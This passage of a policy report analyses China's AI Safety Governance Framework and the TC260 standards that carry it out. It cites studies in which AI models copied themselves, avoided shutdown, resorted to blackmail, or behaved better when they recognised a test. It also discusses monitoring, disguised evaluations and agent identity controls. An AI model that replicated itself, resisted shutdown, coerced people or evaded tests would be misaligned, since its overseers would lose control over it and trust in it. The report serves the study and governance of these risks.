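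Open-weight models fall outside both Chinese documents for another reason. Chinese regulation concentrates on companies that provide AI services and exempts research and the open release of models, according to AI Safety in China's summary of a *Science* article by Chinese legal experts, including the lead drafters of two proposed AI laws. A developer that only publishes weights has no service to monitor and no users whose complaints it has to answer. The experts suggest more caution for frontier models because of possible extreme risks.

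### Unexpected abilities and evasion of oversight

Framework 2.0 connects monitoring with loss of control in one measure, its call for "dynamic monitoring". This is the best evidence that the drafters were considering more than network faults and forbidden content, but the measure does not list any signs a monitor should look for. Lin also reports that the framework stresses monitoring technological trends, which could warn officials that models in general are becoming more dangerous but would not reveal that a particular model had begun to hide what it was doing.

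Chinese researchers have shown how specific such signs could be. Shanghai AI Lab placed 21 language models in situations where copying themselves might seem useful, such as a sudden rise in a system's workload or a cut in the resources available to the model. AI Safety in China describes four steps in the experiment: the model recognises that something needs to change, intends to replicate, creates a copy and checks that the copy works. More than half of the models showed a tendency towards uncontrolled replication. An operator could watch for the creation step by looking for copies that nobody ordered. To detect the intention to replicate, the operator would need access to the model's reasoning, which might misrepresent what the model intends.

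Concordia AI's risk monitoring platform, which tests released models repeatedly, is closer to the Singapore Consensus's idea of monitoring the whole field. Concordia AI launched the platform's second version at the World AI Conference in July 2026. Because the platform tests models rather than observing their use, it can detect a new ability but not a criminal using it.

One reason for the gap may be that influential Chinese institutions do not consider the danger urgent. Concordia AI reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control over artificial general intelligence but ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely in the near term. Given that judgement, it is reasonable for limited monitoring staff to focus on leaks and harmful content first. The argument is weaker for measures that take little staff time, such as recording when an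 agent changes its own permissions.

In an article summarised in HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, calls for better risk monitoring and early warning and for a platform to supervise AI safety. He lists six risks, including political rumours, leaks of secrets and cyberattacks, but none concerns an AI system that escapes human control. He cites two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs that AI is making cyberattacks faster and cheaper. Chinese officials are therefore watching at least one frontier capability closely.

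Some Chinese institutions recognise that cybersecurity practice has limits as a model for AI. In the preface to its 2026 report, the research institute CAICT says that traditional management mechanisms are hard to adapt to AI, whose risks take more complex forms than those of networks or data. For example, a network team usually knows what normal operation looks like, but normal behaviour is less clear for a general-purpose model that does a different job for every user.

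Version 3.0 of the framework goes further. Officials and experts described to CCTV testing throughout a system's life, including emergency tests. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance also wanted industry bodies to pass incident notices to customers and security firms. OhmyNews reports that under the new appendix on agents, each agent should have a unique identity and minimal permissions, and a human should approve high-risk operations. An operator retiring an agent should revoke its credentials and clear any processes still running.

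These controls draw heavily on ordinary information security and resemble the way a company manages staff accounts. They could also help with a danger described in the scientific texts, agents copying themselves without being told to. If every agent needs a registered identity, an operator could search for such copies, because they would have no identity or would share their parent's.

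## Who wrote the framework and what they drew on

Framework 2.0 describes some of the same dangers that scientists do, and its drafters could have learned of them in several ways. Chinese researchers who worked on the international texts could have passed the ideas on. The drafters could also have taken them from older Chinese policy or foreign regulation, or worked them out from the same technology. Chinese policy is the best-documented source, because TC260 itself names a government initiative as the framework's starting point.

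### The drafters

According to Sheehan and Singer, the acknowledgements in version 2.0 list China's most influential technical organisations close to government, along with leading laboratories, universities and companies. Sheehan and Singer name Alibaba and Huawei among the companies, but none of the universities or laboratories.

Three Tsinghua University professors, Xue Lan, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, joined Bengio and colleagues in writing the 2024 *Science* paper on extreme risks, which warned of an irreversible loss of human control. All three have posts at the university's Institute for AI International Governance, where Xue is dean, Yao chairs the academic committee and Zhang sits on it. Alibaba, which contributed to Framework 2.0, has written a paper with the institute, *全球人工智能治理与中国方案*, a draft for comment on global AI governance and China's approach to it. But Alibaba is a very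 large company, and the staff who wrote that paper may never have met those who helped with the framework, so the link does not show that any individual worked on both the *Science* paper and the framework.

Sheehan and Singer, Geopolitechs, SESEC and Jiang all describe the contents of version 2.0, but none reports that it cites any scientific document, including the International AI Safety Report, the Singapore Consensus and the IDAIS statements. This is only weak evidence that the drafters did not use these documents, because guidance for companies rarely has footnotes.

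The drafting process may explain part of the text. Geopolitechs describes the making of version 1.0 as a "consensus-driven process", in which TC260 gathered views from across the AI community so that industry would accept the result. A company has little reason to object to a general warning about self-replicating AI, which requires nothing of it, but a rule that it must test models for weapons uplift and withhold any that fail could block a release. Such a process would tend to keep the hazards scientists warn about and drop the methods they propose, whether or not anyone involved had read their work, and this is roughly what happened.

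### What officials and commentators say

In CAC's announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, a CNCERT/CC official says that version 2.0 follows "global trends in AI development" and "deepens consensus on AI safety, ethics, and governance". The trends are in the technology, and the consensus is one the framework is supposed to build, so neither phrase refers to the existing scientific consensus. The official does not mention scientists as a source. In Science and Technology Daily, Lin similarly presents promoting global consensus as one of the framework's aims.

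Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory comes closer to the scientists' concerns. In the commentary that Jiang quotes, he writes that the framework protects the "bottom line" of national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. He also says the new category of derivative risks goes beyond familiar topics such as harmful content and "cognitive confrontation". Human survival is a theme of the international statements, but "bottom line" is a common phrase in Chinese politics, and Wang lists national security first.

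Hong Yanqing is the most explicit about foreign ideas. He presents version 2.0 as a response to ideas that already have international agreement, citing "trustworthy AI" and "AI for good". Neither concept is specific to the scientific work on extreme risks. An expert group appointed by the European Commission published guidelines for trustworthy AI in 2019, and the G20, which includes China, adopted AI principles that use the same term that year. "AI for Good" has been the name of a UN summit since 2017, and the phrase was already in version 1.0, as DLA Piper's *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024) shows.

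Hong also considers the attention to extreme risks a main change in version 2.0, but neither Jiang nor Sheehan and Singer quote him linking that change to international agreement. The international norms he credits concern ethics and the labelling of AI-generated content. Claiming that China adopted the scientists' view of extreme risks would go further than he does.

### The Global AI Governance Initiative and older Chinese texts

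TC260 states in the introduction to version 1.0 that it wrote the framework to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. Some shared wording supports this. The framework, as quoted by DLA Piper, describes AI as "a new area of human development", and the Initiative opens with the same description. Both documents also include the principles of putting people at the centre and developing AI for good.

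The Initiative also calls for AI that "always remains under human control" and for trustworthy technologies that people can review, monitor and trace. The fifth principle of Framework 2.0 combines phrases on trustworthiness and human control that were next to each other in this Chinese government text two years earlier. The Initiative proposes testing and assessment based on levels of risk, and it asks countries to stop terrorists and extremist forces from misusing AI. Both groups reappear in the 2.0 passage on weapons.

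The commitment to human control is older still. In September 2021, before ChatGPT existed and two years before the first IDAIS meeting, an expert committee under the science ministry issued ethical norms for AI. The norms gave people the right to suspend an AI system's operation at any time and called for AI to always remain under human control. The circuit breakers in Framework 2.0 are a more technical version of that right.

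Xue Lan chaired that committee and so helped set China's domestic principles. He later signed an international warning about extreme risks, so "Chinese policy" and "shared experts" are not entirely separate sources.

Party leaders supplied other phrases. Xi told a Politburo study session in October 2018 that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable", and Hong used the same three words in 2025 to explain the fifth principle. CAICT notes in *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024) that the Initiative calls for progress on safety, reliability, controllability and fairness. At another study session in April 2025, Xi called for systems of technology monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Five months later, the drafters of version 2.0 proposed a very similar sequence of advance assessment, dynamic monitoring and emergency response to address loss of control.

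Chinese officials have long used "controllable" for technology that foreign suppliers cannot cut off or secretly manipulate, and the word also covers chatbots that don't produce forbidden political content. Leadership statements can therefore explain why the drafters would put control among their principles. They are a much weaker explanation for the drafters' worry about systems that copy themselves or seek power, because neither the Initiative nor the Politburo readouts mention such systems.

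### The 2025 Action Plan and foreign regulation

The Chinese government released the Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, seven weeks before version 2.0. In the plan's safety section, the government calls for risk assessment, management by category and grade, a system for testing risks, and the sharing of information about threats, all of which are also in Framework 2.0. Officials probably prepared the two documents in parallel, since seven weeks is a short time for the plan to influence a framework that many organisations were drafting together. Grading and emergency plans were already in version 1.0, ten months before the Action Plan.

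*全球人工智能治理趋势* (2026), by Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University, discusses the Action Plan mainly as a programme for giving developing countries access to computing power, open-source models, training and a voice in rule-making. It describes safety as a minimum that countries must maintain and capacity building as a growing priority. The Action Plan therefore accounts better for the framework's passages on cooperation than for its warnings about catastrophe.

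The framework shows clearer signs of foreign regulatory influence in its treatment of ordinary risks than of extreme ones. Hong says that its advice on labelling and tracing AI-generated content is in line with American and European approaches. This similarity does not show who borrowed from whom, because China's rules on synthetic media already required labels in January 2023, before the EU had adopted its AI Act. *Navigating Global AI Governance*, by ISACA, an international association of IT auditors, treats that act and Framework 2.0 as "two distinct philosophies" of risk management.

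Chinese institutes study foreign practice systematically. CAICT writes that its 2024 report draws on international action, the efforts of individual economies and industry experience, and CAICT sees the understanding of AI risk converging globally. A drafter who used such a digest could pick up an idea from a scientific report, a foreign law or a company policy without knowing which.

### Influence through shared experts

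A scientific idea could reach the framework in a few steps. A Chinese researcher signs an international statement or works on a report. Somebody from the researcher's institution joins the drafting group and proposes a sentence, the other members accept it, and CAC does not remove it. The acknowledgements suggest that suitable institutions took part, but they don't show whether anyone proposed such a sentence.

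The strongest textual evidence is in version 1.0 of the framework. Chinese and Western scientists agreed on five red lines at the IDAIS meeting in Beijing in March 2024, and version 1.0, which TC260 published six months later, contains something close to four of them.

| Beijing red line (March 2024) | Framework 1.0 (September 2024) | Older Chinese policy on the topic |
|---|---|---|
| AI copies or improves itself without human approval | AI replicates itself | None obvious |
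| AI unduly increases its own power | AI seeks external power and control over humans | None obvious |
| AI helps people design weapons of mass destruction | AI helps non-experts make such weapons | Non-proliferation and export control rules |
| AI carries out serious cyberattacks by itself | AI finds and exploits vulnerabilities automatically | Cybersecurity rules |
| AI misleads its designers or regulators about its dangers | Not mentioned | None obvious |

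The first two rows are the best evidence for scientific influence because their subjects had no obvious precedent in Chinese policy. The weapons and cyber rows add little, since Chinese officials had dealt with both subjects for decades. The framework omits the Beijing statement's fifth line, on deception, which counts against direct copying, although drafters who knew the statement might have deliberately left deception out because it looked too speculative for a cybersecurity committee.

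By early 2024, several American AI companies had also published policies covering weapons, cyberattacks and models that act autonomously, so a Chinese engineer could have found this list there instead of in the red lines.

Contact between the two communities grew before version 2.0. On 3 December 2024, Concordia AI and Singapore's AI Verify Foundation convened more than 20 researchers and professionals from over six countries to work towards an international consensus on AI safety testing. As is normal for such meetings, the organisers did not attribute remarks to individuals, so readers of the summary can't tell who contributed which ideas.

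*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association as a pivotal development for the governance of frontier AI in China, though one that faces substantial domestic challenges. The association hosted a session at the World AI Conference on 26 July 2025 with Yao, Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and David Patterson, all Turing Award winners. At the session, the head of CAICT and representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai laboratory and other institutions released new voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies, which added frontier risks and international cooperation to a version from December 2024.

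Chinese institutions close to policy shared a stage with the chair of the International AI Safety Report during the last weeks of the framework's drafting, and were also adding frontier risks to a document of their own. The meeting came too late to explain most of the extreme risks in Framework 2.0, because those date from 2024.

The newsletter Geopolitechs says academics and prominent commentators debate AI governance intensely, but that much of this discussion seems to have had limited influence on policy. Its main evidence is that the regulator, CAC, has not rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI. That is a reasonable argument about law, where a new duty affects companies and ministries, but it is weaker for a voluntary framework, which is easy to change and which TC260 wrote with help from researchers. Experts could have considerable influence on the wording of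 such documents while having very little on what companies must do.

### Parallel reasoning from the same technology

The drafters may simply have looked at the same systems as the scientists and reached similar conclusions. The preface to Version 2.0 mentions reasoning models and small, efficient open-source models that make AI much easier to deploy. The new passages on retrieval, malicious models and sudden leaps in intelligence all follow naturally from these developments. Chinese developers had released many of the open models, so their engineers could have explained the risks.

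Andrew Yao had a similar reaction. *AI's Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* (Jin, 2025) reports an interview from the July conference in which he said that artificial general intelligence was arriving faster than anticipated. He added that safety matters more because AI lacks the theoretical guarantees of traditional algorithms. A drafter could have taken this view from Yao or formed it after briefly using a reasoning model.

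Chinese political thinking also has its own tradition of worst-case planning. Officials use "bottom-line thinking" to mean preparing for the worst outcome and deciding in advance what must not happen. Weng (2025), a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, applies the idea to AI in *从二阶防控到四阶规避*. Weng argues that studies of AI safety treat it too much like an ordinary social risk, and uses the Chernobyl accident as a metaphor for what they overlook. This leads Weng to safety thresholds, worst-case design and redundancy, which are familiar ideas in AI safety research. The paper is one student's work and has no official authority, but a drafter trained in the same tradition could easily have reasoned the same way.

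This explanation fits self-awareness best. Both versions of the framework include it, although the scientific texts do not treat it as necessary for loss of control. Yao Xu and colleagues list the birth of AI consciousness first among possible "black swan" events, meaning sudden developments with huge consequences, ahead of capabilities that exceed human understanding and of deception. They acknowledge that Bengio and others see the question differently. Their report came out in July 2026, so it cannot be a source for the framework, but it suggests that Chinese policy writers worry about AI becoming conscious independently of the scientific texts.

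Parallel reasoning does not easily explain the rest of the warning in version 1.0. By September 2024, ordinary users and regulators had seen chatbots make mistakes, leak data and produce forbidden content, but they had not seen one copy itself to another server or try to gain power. Somebody in the drafting group must have come across the last two ideas in theoretical or experimental work, or in fiction, and found them serious enough to include.

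### Diplomatic signalling

China might have included the scientists' concerns to present itself as a responsible AI power. The English translations and the tie to a diplomatic initiative suggest this. Geopolitechs notes that version 2.0 also calls for advancing global rules through the UN, APEC, the G20 and BRICS, whereas version 1.0 mostly encouraged openness and sharing good practice. Hong says the labelling and deepfake measures show China's willingness to cooperate.

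Sheehan and Singer think the framework's main audience is domestic, and that abroad it is only a way for China to lead by example. One of their better arguments is that China used the UN meetings a week after the launch to introduce a different proposal, the "AI+ International Cooperation Initiative", which encourages other countries to spread AI through their economies. AGORA, a database of AI policies at Georgetown University, also classifies the first version as applying mainly to the private sector in its entry *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)*.

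The choice of risks also does not fit a diplomatic motive well. Wang Dong and Zhang Xueyu of Peking University, in *全球人工智能治理的中国愿景* (2025), present China's position at the July conference as a response to developing countries that want a fair technological order. Warnings about AI seizing control do little for governments whose main problem is access to computing power. Western governments and scientists would be a more natural audience. But Yao Xu and colleagues report that Western governments were playing down safety in 2025 in favor of competition and growth, just as TC260 was making extreme risks more prominent. China could still gain by looking more careful than its rivals, though a domestic cybersecurity event was a strange place to release the document for that purpose.

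The English translation is firmer than the Chinese on testing for loss of control, which might be meant to impress foreign readers, but it is weaker in the fifth principle. Translators trying to reassure foreigners would presumably have strengthened both passages, so the differences are more likely due to haste.

Signalling probably explains the framework's presentation, including the bilingual text and the language of shared consensus. It is a poor explanation for the technical countermeasures, life-cycle guidelines and risk grades, which would take a lot of work to produce just as a signal.

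### Evidence that would decide between them

An overlap between the framework's contributors and the scientists would be only weak evidence that the scientific documents influenced the drafters. China's community of AI policy experts is small, and its leading universities appear on many lists of contributors. Suppose an observer is 30% confident that there was such influence, and that a shared institution would turn up 95% of the time if there was and 80% of the time if there was not. Finding one should raise the observer's confidence only to about 34%.

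A distinctive phrase would be far more informative. If a sentence that closely follows a scientific text would appear 20% of the time with influence and 1% of the time without it, finding one would raise the same 30% probability to about 90%. Not finding one would lower it only to about 26%, because drafters usually put ideas into their own words. These figures are invented to illustrate why comparing texts is worth more effort than counting names.

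The comparison should use Chinese texts. Researchers could check whether the five items in the 1.0 warning follow the wording of Tsinghua's available translation of the Science paper or that of an earlier Chinese document. Shared oddities are especially useful evidence of a link between texts. An earlier Chinese text that listed resource acquisition, self-replication, self-awareness and power-seeking in the same order would be a very strong candidate for the source.

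Dated drafts would help show what influenced version 2.0. If the passage on sudden leaps was added in February 2025, shortly after both the first full International AI Safety Report and the release of DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, the date alone couldn't show which one prompted it, but a drafter's comment in the margin could. Interviews might also help, although participants have reasons to exaggerate their own influence, and officials may prefer to credit the Initiative.

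Signalling has to be tested differently, by checking whether Chinese authorities pursue the extreme risks in technical documents that few foreigners read, such as standards and licensing rules. These cost companies money and bring little diplomatic credit. If they include real test requirements for loss of control and weapons uplift, it will be hard to argue that the framework was written for show.

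Current evidence suggests that the principle of human control and the risk grades originated mainly in China, and that most of the 2025 additions follow from visible changes in the technology. Self-replication and power-seeking are the ideas most likely to have come from the scientists, probably before September 2024 and through Chinese experts or the wider literature. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus are the two texts most often described as the international consensus, but they are among the least likely sources because the framework's main warnings predate both.

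## From the framework to technical standards

TC260 writes both the framework and most of the standards that could apply its recommendations to companies, so it largely decides which ideas become requirements that an assessor can check. Its main standards contain detailed duties on monitoring a service after release and some on keeping people in control. The tests in these standards measure what a model outputs, but none measures whether the model could help build a weapon, deceive its overseers or copy itself.

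### TC260's plan for AI standards

TC260 published a plan for carrying out version 1.0 less than five months after the framework itself. Between 26 January and 21 February 2025 it took comments on a draft AI Safety Standards System, which sets out the standards China already had and those it still needed. According to SESEC's *TC260 Calls for Comments on the Draft AI Security Standards System* (2025), TC260 took the seven groups of risk in Framework 1.0, from flaws in models to ethical harms, and matched standards to them in an annex. (SESEC writes "security" where others write "safety" because the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.)

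At that point TC260 had published 12 recommended national standards on AI, one technical document and three implementation guidelines. It was working on one mandatory standard, six recommended ones and another guideline. A technical document can later become a national standard, so the committee can put requirements into use early and make them national standards after companies have tried them.

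MLex's *China releases draft AI security-standards framework for public consultation* (2025) lists the draft's branches: foundations, management, key technologies, testing and evaluation, and products and applications. A test for dangerous capabilities would belong under testing and evaluation.

Because the plan matches standards to groups of risks, it can look complete while leaving out the extreme ones. Version 1.0 put the warning about AI escaping human control in the same ethical group as discrimination. A standard on discrimination would give that group an entry in the annex without addressing AI that copies itself.

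The plan was also soon outdated. The consultation opened three days before the first full International AI Safety Report came out, and eight months later Framework 2.0 added derivative risks, a category the annex could not have covered. SESEC had expected new Chinese standards to largely follow the framework's basic elements, and the later draft standard on grading AI risks is consistent with that.

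TC260 is not the only committee working on AI safety standards. CAICT reports that a standards committee under the industry ministry published its own guide to AI safety standards for industry and information technology in July 2025. Either committee's plans could cover frontier models.

### Registration under the 2023 Interim Measures

A recommended standard gains force when a regulator uses it to decide whether a company may operate. For generative AI, the legal basis is the Interim Measures that CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023. Under Article 17, a provider whose public service could shape opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. The article does not define a good assessment. In February 2024, TC260 issued a technical document, TC260-003, which SESEC says set a clear standard for the assessment.

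Under the first draft of that document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), the company or an outside body it hires checks the service against every provision and marks each one "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", with evidence. If the service does not conform to a provision, the company can describe another measure that it believes has the same effect. The company then submits the results with its application.

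The regulator therefore reads the company's own account of how well it meets a voluntary standard. A company may legally ignore a GB/T standard, but it can't offer a public chatbot of this kind without registering, and regulators can suspend the service of a provider that refuses to comply. In the 2024 document, TC260 also told providers who build on another company's foundation model to choose one that was already registered, so a model developer who wants Chinese app makers as customers has a commercial reason to register too.

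The standard has this force only where registration is required. The Interim Measures cover services for the public in China, so a company that uses a very capable model only in its own laboratories does not have to register it. Officials introduced registration mainly to control what large audiences see, which largely explains why the standard measures content.

Registration is only one of the regulator's tools. CAICT describes China's approach as a chain of algorithm registration, safety assessment and enforcement campaigns, including a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI.

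### What GB/T 45654-2025 tests

SAMR and SAC issued the national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which is based on TC260-003, almost five months before Framework 2.0. The standard can therefore show how Chinese regulators had already handled the scientists' ideas, but not what they took from version 2.0.

The core of the standard is a list of 31 risks in five groups. The last column shows how many questions on each risk a company needs in its test set.

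| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, loss of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly wrong medical information | 20 |

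The whole set must contain at least 2,000 questions, and the company should update it every month. Assessors draw at least 1,000 of the questions and check the model's answers by hand, then draw at least 1,000 and check those answers with software. The model can pass only if at least 90% of its answers are free of all 31 risks.

Assessors also ask the model 300 questions it should refuse and 300 it should answer. It must refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. The second set must include questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse every question on a sensitive topic.

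ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* concludes that political censorship is the standard's "bottom line", since some requirements cover only the first two groups of risks and some tests are stricter for the first. The risks in the other groups also mostly concern what an answer contains, such as a false statement or someone else's copyrighted text.

The test measures a model's average performance well. A model that answers acceptably 88% of the time would have only about a 3% chance of reaching 90% on a sample of 1,000 questions. But the average can hide a complete failure on one risk. If assessors draw 1,000 questions from a set of 2,000, a risk with 50 questions in the set supplies about 25 of them. The model could fail all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points. That may be tolerable if the risk is insults about somebody's occupation, but even one usable answer on how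 to make a nerve agent could be unacceptable.

The list does not mention weapons of mass destruction. The closest item is the promotion of terrorism, but a recipe for a toxin does not in itself promote terrorism. An assessor could place weapons content in the catch-all category for "other content prohibited by laws and administrative regulations", but companies do not have to write weapons questions for that category. The tests also assess the model's outputs with its refusals in place.

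### Monitoring duties in the standard

GB/T 45654-2025 has stricter requirements for monitoring after release. Providers must continuously monitor user input to catch attacks such as hidden instructions and attempts to steal data. They must also evaluate the model regularly, prepare emergency measures and repeat their safety assessment after important updates. They need enough monitoring staff for the size of the service and must suspend users who repeatedly enter illegal content.

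The standard also applies to some models that run outside the provider's servers. If a model runs on a phone or another device, the provider must build in a module that checks the model's output and keeps safety logs, and it must send security updates when the device goes online. These requirements cover products that a company still maintains, but not modified copies of downloaded weights.

An assessor verifies most of these duties by reading documents. For monitoring, the assessor looks for a description of the system, a method for detecting attacks, and logs. A company with thorough paperwork could pass even if its staff rarely acted on what they saw while monitoring.

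The required remedy is also designed for bad content. When monitoring reveals a safety issue, the provider must promptly deal with it and improve the model through further training. This is a sensible way to correct offensive answers, but it is less reliable for a model that deceives people, because the training may teach it to hide the deception better. The monitoring clauses do not require the provider to inform a regulator or other developers, though the separate rules on cybersecurity incidents may apply if the harm is serious.

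### The warning of February 2024

TC260-003, the predecessor of GB/T 45654-2025, is dated 29 February 2024 and contained a warning that the newer standard lacks. In its general provisions, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the misuse of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

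The general provisions of the first draft, dated 11 October 2023, do not include this passage, so TC260 added it in the four and a half months between the two texts. The Bletchley Declaration was issued in that period, three weeks after the draft, as were Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative and the first IDAIS statement.

The Bletchley Declaration could explain part of the passage, since it singles out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern. It does not mention AI that copies or modifies itself, so the drafters must have found those ideas elsewhere. In late 2023, researchers and some American AI companies were discussing deception, self-replication, cyberattacks and biological weapons together. The passage looks much more like that discussion than like anything in TC260's October draft, so some foreign or scientific influence is likely.

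The date also weakens the case that the Beijing red lines were the source of the self-replication warning in Framework 1.0. TC260-003 included a warning about self-replication the month before the scientists agreed on those lines, and Framework 1.0 could have reused it. This does not apply to power-seeking, which TC260-003 does not mention. TC260-003 does mention deception, but Framework 1.0, which the same committee released six months later, does not.

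Even in 2024 the warning had little practical effect. TC260's assessment chapter covered training data, generated content and refusals, but none of these assessments would test whether a model could deceive or copy itself. A provider could satisfy the warning by stating in its report that it had been cautious.

GB/T 45654-2025 includes no such passage in its requirements or its list of risks. One likely reason is that the drafters gave each requirement an assessment method, an expected result and a verdict of compliant or non-compliant, and there was no agreed way to assess caution like that. They may also have thought the topic belonged in Framework 1.0, which came out while they were turning the technical document into a standard.

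Ignorance of the problem is a less likely reason for the omission. The drafters include Pan Xudong and Yang Min, almost certainly the Fudan University researchers who reported in December 2024 that two openly available models could copy themselves. Fudan and the developer DeepSeek are among the drafting organisations.

The warning therefore disappeared from the document that regulators use for registration just as it became more prominent in the framework. Companies now find it in a text they can ignore. If TC260 had kept one vague sentence about it in the standard, that sentence would have changed little by itself, but later drafters could have added a test to it.

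### The training-data standard

To limit models' knowledge of weapons, Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0 rely mainly on keeping sensitive data out of training. The national standard on training data, GB/T 45652-2025, was the obvious place to make this a requirement. SAMR and SAC finalised it in April 2025. However, CSET (2025), the Georgetown University centre that translates many of these documents, had found no public copy of the full text by December 2025. It notes that TC260 now often takes months to publish new generative AI standards.

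The public version is the April 2024 draft of the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*. It mainly addresses data leaks, theft and poisoning (planting false or harmful material in the data). Providers must record the source of each piece of data, keep logs, monitor the data for security problems and have an emergency plan. They must also look for content in 29 risk categories and filter it enough to make harmful output less likely.

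The categories have the same four headings as the first four groups in GB/T 45654-2025, and none of the headings concerns weapons. The draft predates Framework 1.0, so it could not have reflected the framework's advice. But GB/T 45654-2025, which came out seven months after that advice, also tells providers to filter training data for the same 29 types of content. Unless the unpublished text is very different, neither standard requires the framework's main weapons safeguard.

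The numerical target would not work for weapons data anyway. Under GB/T 45654-2025, at least 96% of the training data sampled must be free of listed content in a manual check, and at least 98% in a software check. Suppose a data set contains a billion documents, of which 100 are useful weapons manuals and the rest are harmless. Before any filtering, 99.99999% of the documents are harmless, so the developer would easily pass both checks and could still train its model on every manual. To exclude rare and dangerous documents, the developer has to search for them specifically.

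### The January 2026 draft guide

The clearest link between Framework 2.0 and a more practical text is a January 2026 draft practice guide on the safe use of AI in all sectors. In it, TC260 tells organisations to use Framework 2.0 to identify their risks, and takes its definitions of an agent, an adversarial attack and data poisoning from the framework. The drafting group included CNCERT/CC, two large state banks, data centres under the health, education and emergency authorities, and companies such as Huawei and Alibaba Cloud.

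The guide covers seven stages, from planning to retirement. During planning, an organisation grades the application's risk on a five-level scale and assesses how mature each participating company's safety management is. A company's maturity level must be at least as high as the application's risk level. If a hospital graded a diagnostic system at level 4 and its supplier only reached level 3, the supplier would have to improve or the hospital would have to find another supplier.

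One of the guide's six principles is that people keep final control over AI applications. To put this into practice, the guide calls for plans for one-click takeover, a return to an earlier version and emergency shutdown in extreme situations. Organisations should also name a person with primary responsibility for safety and record key decisions. These measures are specific enough that an outsider could check whether an organisation has carried them out.

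These measures are still mostly designed for engineering failures. For systems that interact with people in physical space, the guide calls for an easy way for a person to shut them down after *shikong* (loss of control). This fits a robot arm that keeps moving after a fault, but the guide does not discuss a system that tries to prevent its own shutdown.

Its tests depend on what the application does:

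- If it generates content, testers check the safeguards against illegal, false or misleading output.
- If it controls machinery, they check for unplanned collisions, violent shaking and frequent freezing.
- If it supports major decisions, they check whether people can understand the decision, whether disturbed input changes it, and whether the system contains backdoors.

Developers adjust the model and test again if the result falls slightly short of the safety target, and go back to design if it falls far short. Few other passages in the Chinese texts define a response to a bad result. But testers could complete all three sets of checks without learning whether the model gives novices useful help with a pathogen. The section on training data has the same gap. Its instructions focus on removing illegal content and private information and omit the weapons data that Framework 2.0 calls for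 excluding.

The monitoring provisions are stronger. Organisations should repeat the safety tests every year and whenever routine monitoring shows a small change in risk. After a major incident, or a marked change in the application's setting, intelligence or scale, they should check whether the safety design still works and return to planning if it does not. A sharp rise in a model's abilities would therefore be a reason to reassess it, even without an accident.

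The guide was only a draft for comment. TC260 plans companion guides for particular sectors. These could matter more if a banking or health regulator makes following them a condition for using AI.

### Ethics, agents and tests for deception

Human control also appears in TC260's 2026 technical document on ethical safety. SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026) lists nine principles, and the seventh, controllability and trustworthiness, has the gloss "Control Remains with Humans". Maintaining human control is also a minimum requirement in the general guidelines. This is the same idea as the framework's fifth principle. The earlier technical document became a national standard, and this one could too.

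Outlook India reported that a mandatory standard on AI agents was being drafted, and that standard may be more important. Loss of control is easiest to regulate in agents, because an assessor can check an agent's permissions and whether somebody can withdraw them.

Testing for deception is much harder to standardise. CAICT's January 2026 report shows that Chinese specialists know the evidence. It cites an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model avoided shutdown in seven of 100 runs, and a test scenario in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 84% of the time. It also cites research suggesting that capable models behave better when they recognise a test.

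CAICT says developers are still exploring ways to test for such behaviour. One is to confuse the model about whether it is in training, testing or real use, so that it can't adjust its behaviour accordingly. Another is to disguise a check for a hidden dangerous ability as a routine task. A third is to monitor the model's written reasoning together with its output. Western laboratories and research groups, which CAICT credits by name, use these methods.

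According to CAICT, there is no authoritative, unified benchmark for AI safety, and different institutions' results are hard to compare. Companies that use AI also find it difficult to estimate the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons. This is a fair reason not to put a pass rate for deception into a national standard in 2026, but a weaker reason to leave out any duty to test, because TC260 could require developers to run a test and keep the results without setting a passing score.

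### What version 3.0 adds

TC260 released version 3.0 of the framework almost exactly a year after version 2.0. This fits Geopolitechs' expectation that CAC would use annual updates to keep its influence without issuing new binding rules.

The main addition on loss of control is the appendix on agents. Its rules on identities, permissions and human approval are easier to turn into standards than the older warning about self-awareness, because an assessor can check compliance by counting unregistered agents or reading an approval log.

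If OhmyNews is right that the text discusses models that behaved deceptively in evaluations, TC260 has raised deception again in a document two and a half years after first warning about it. The drafters did not mention a test for weapons uplift in their comments to CCTV.

The appendix's rules for retiring agents go further on monitoring than the January guide does. The guide tells organisations to destroy model files and data so that nobody can restore them, but does not cover agents still active elsewhere.

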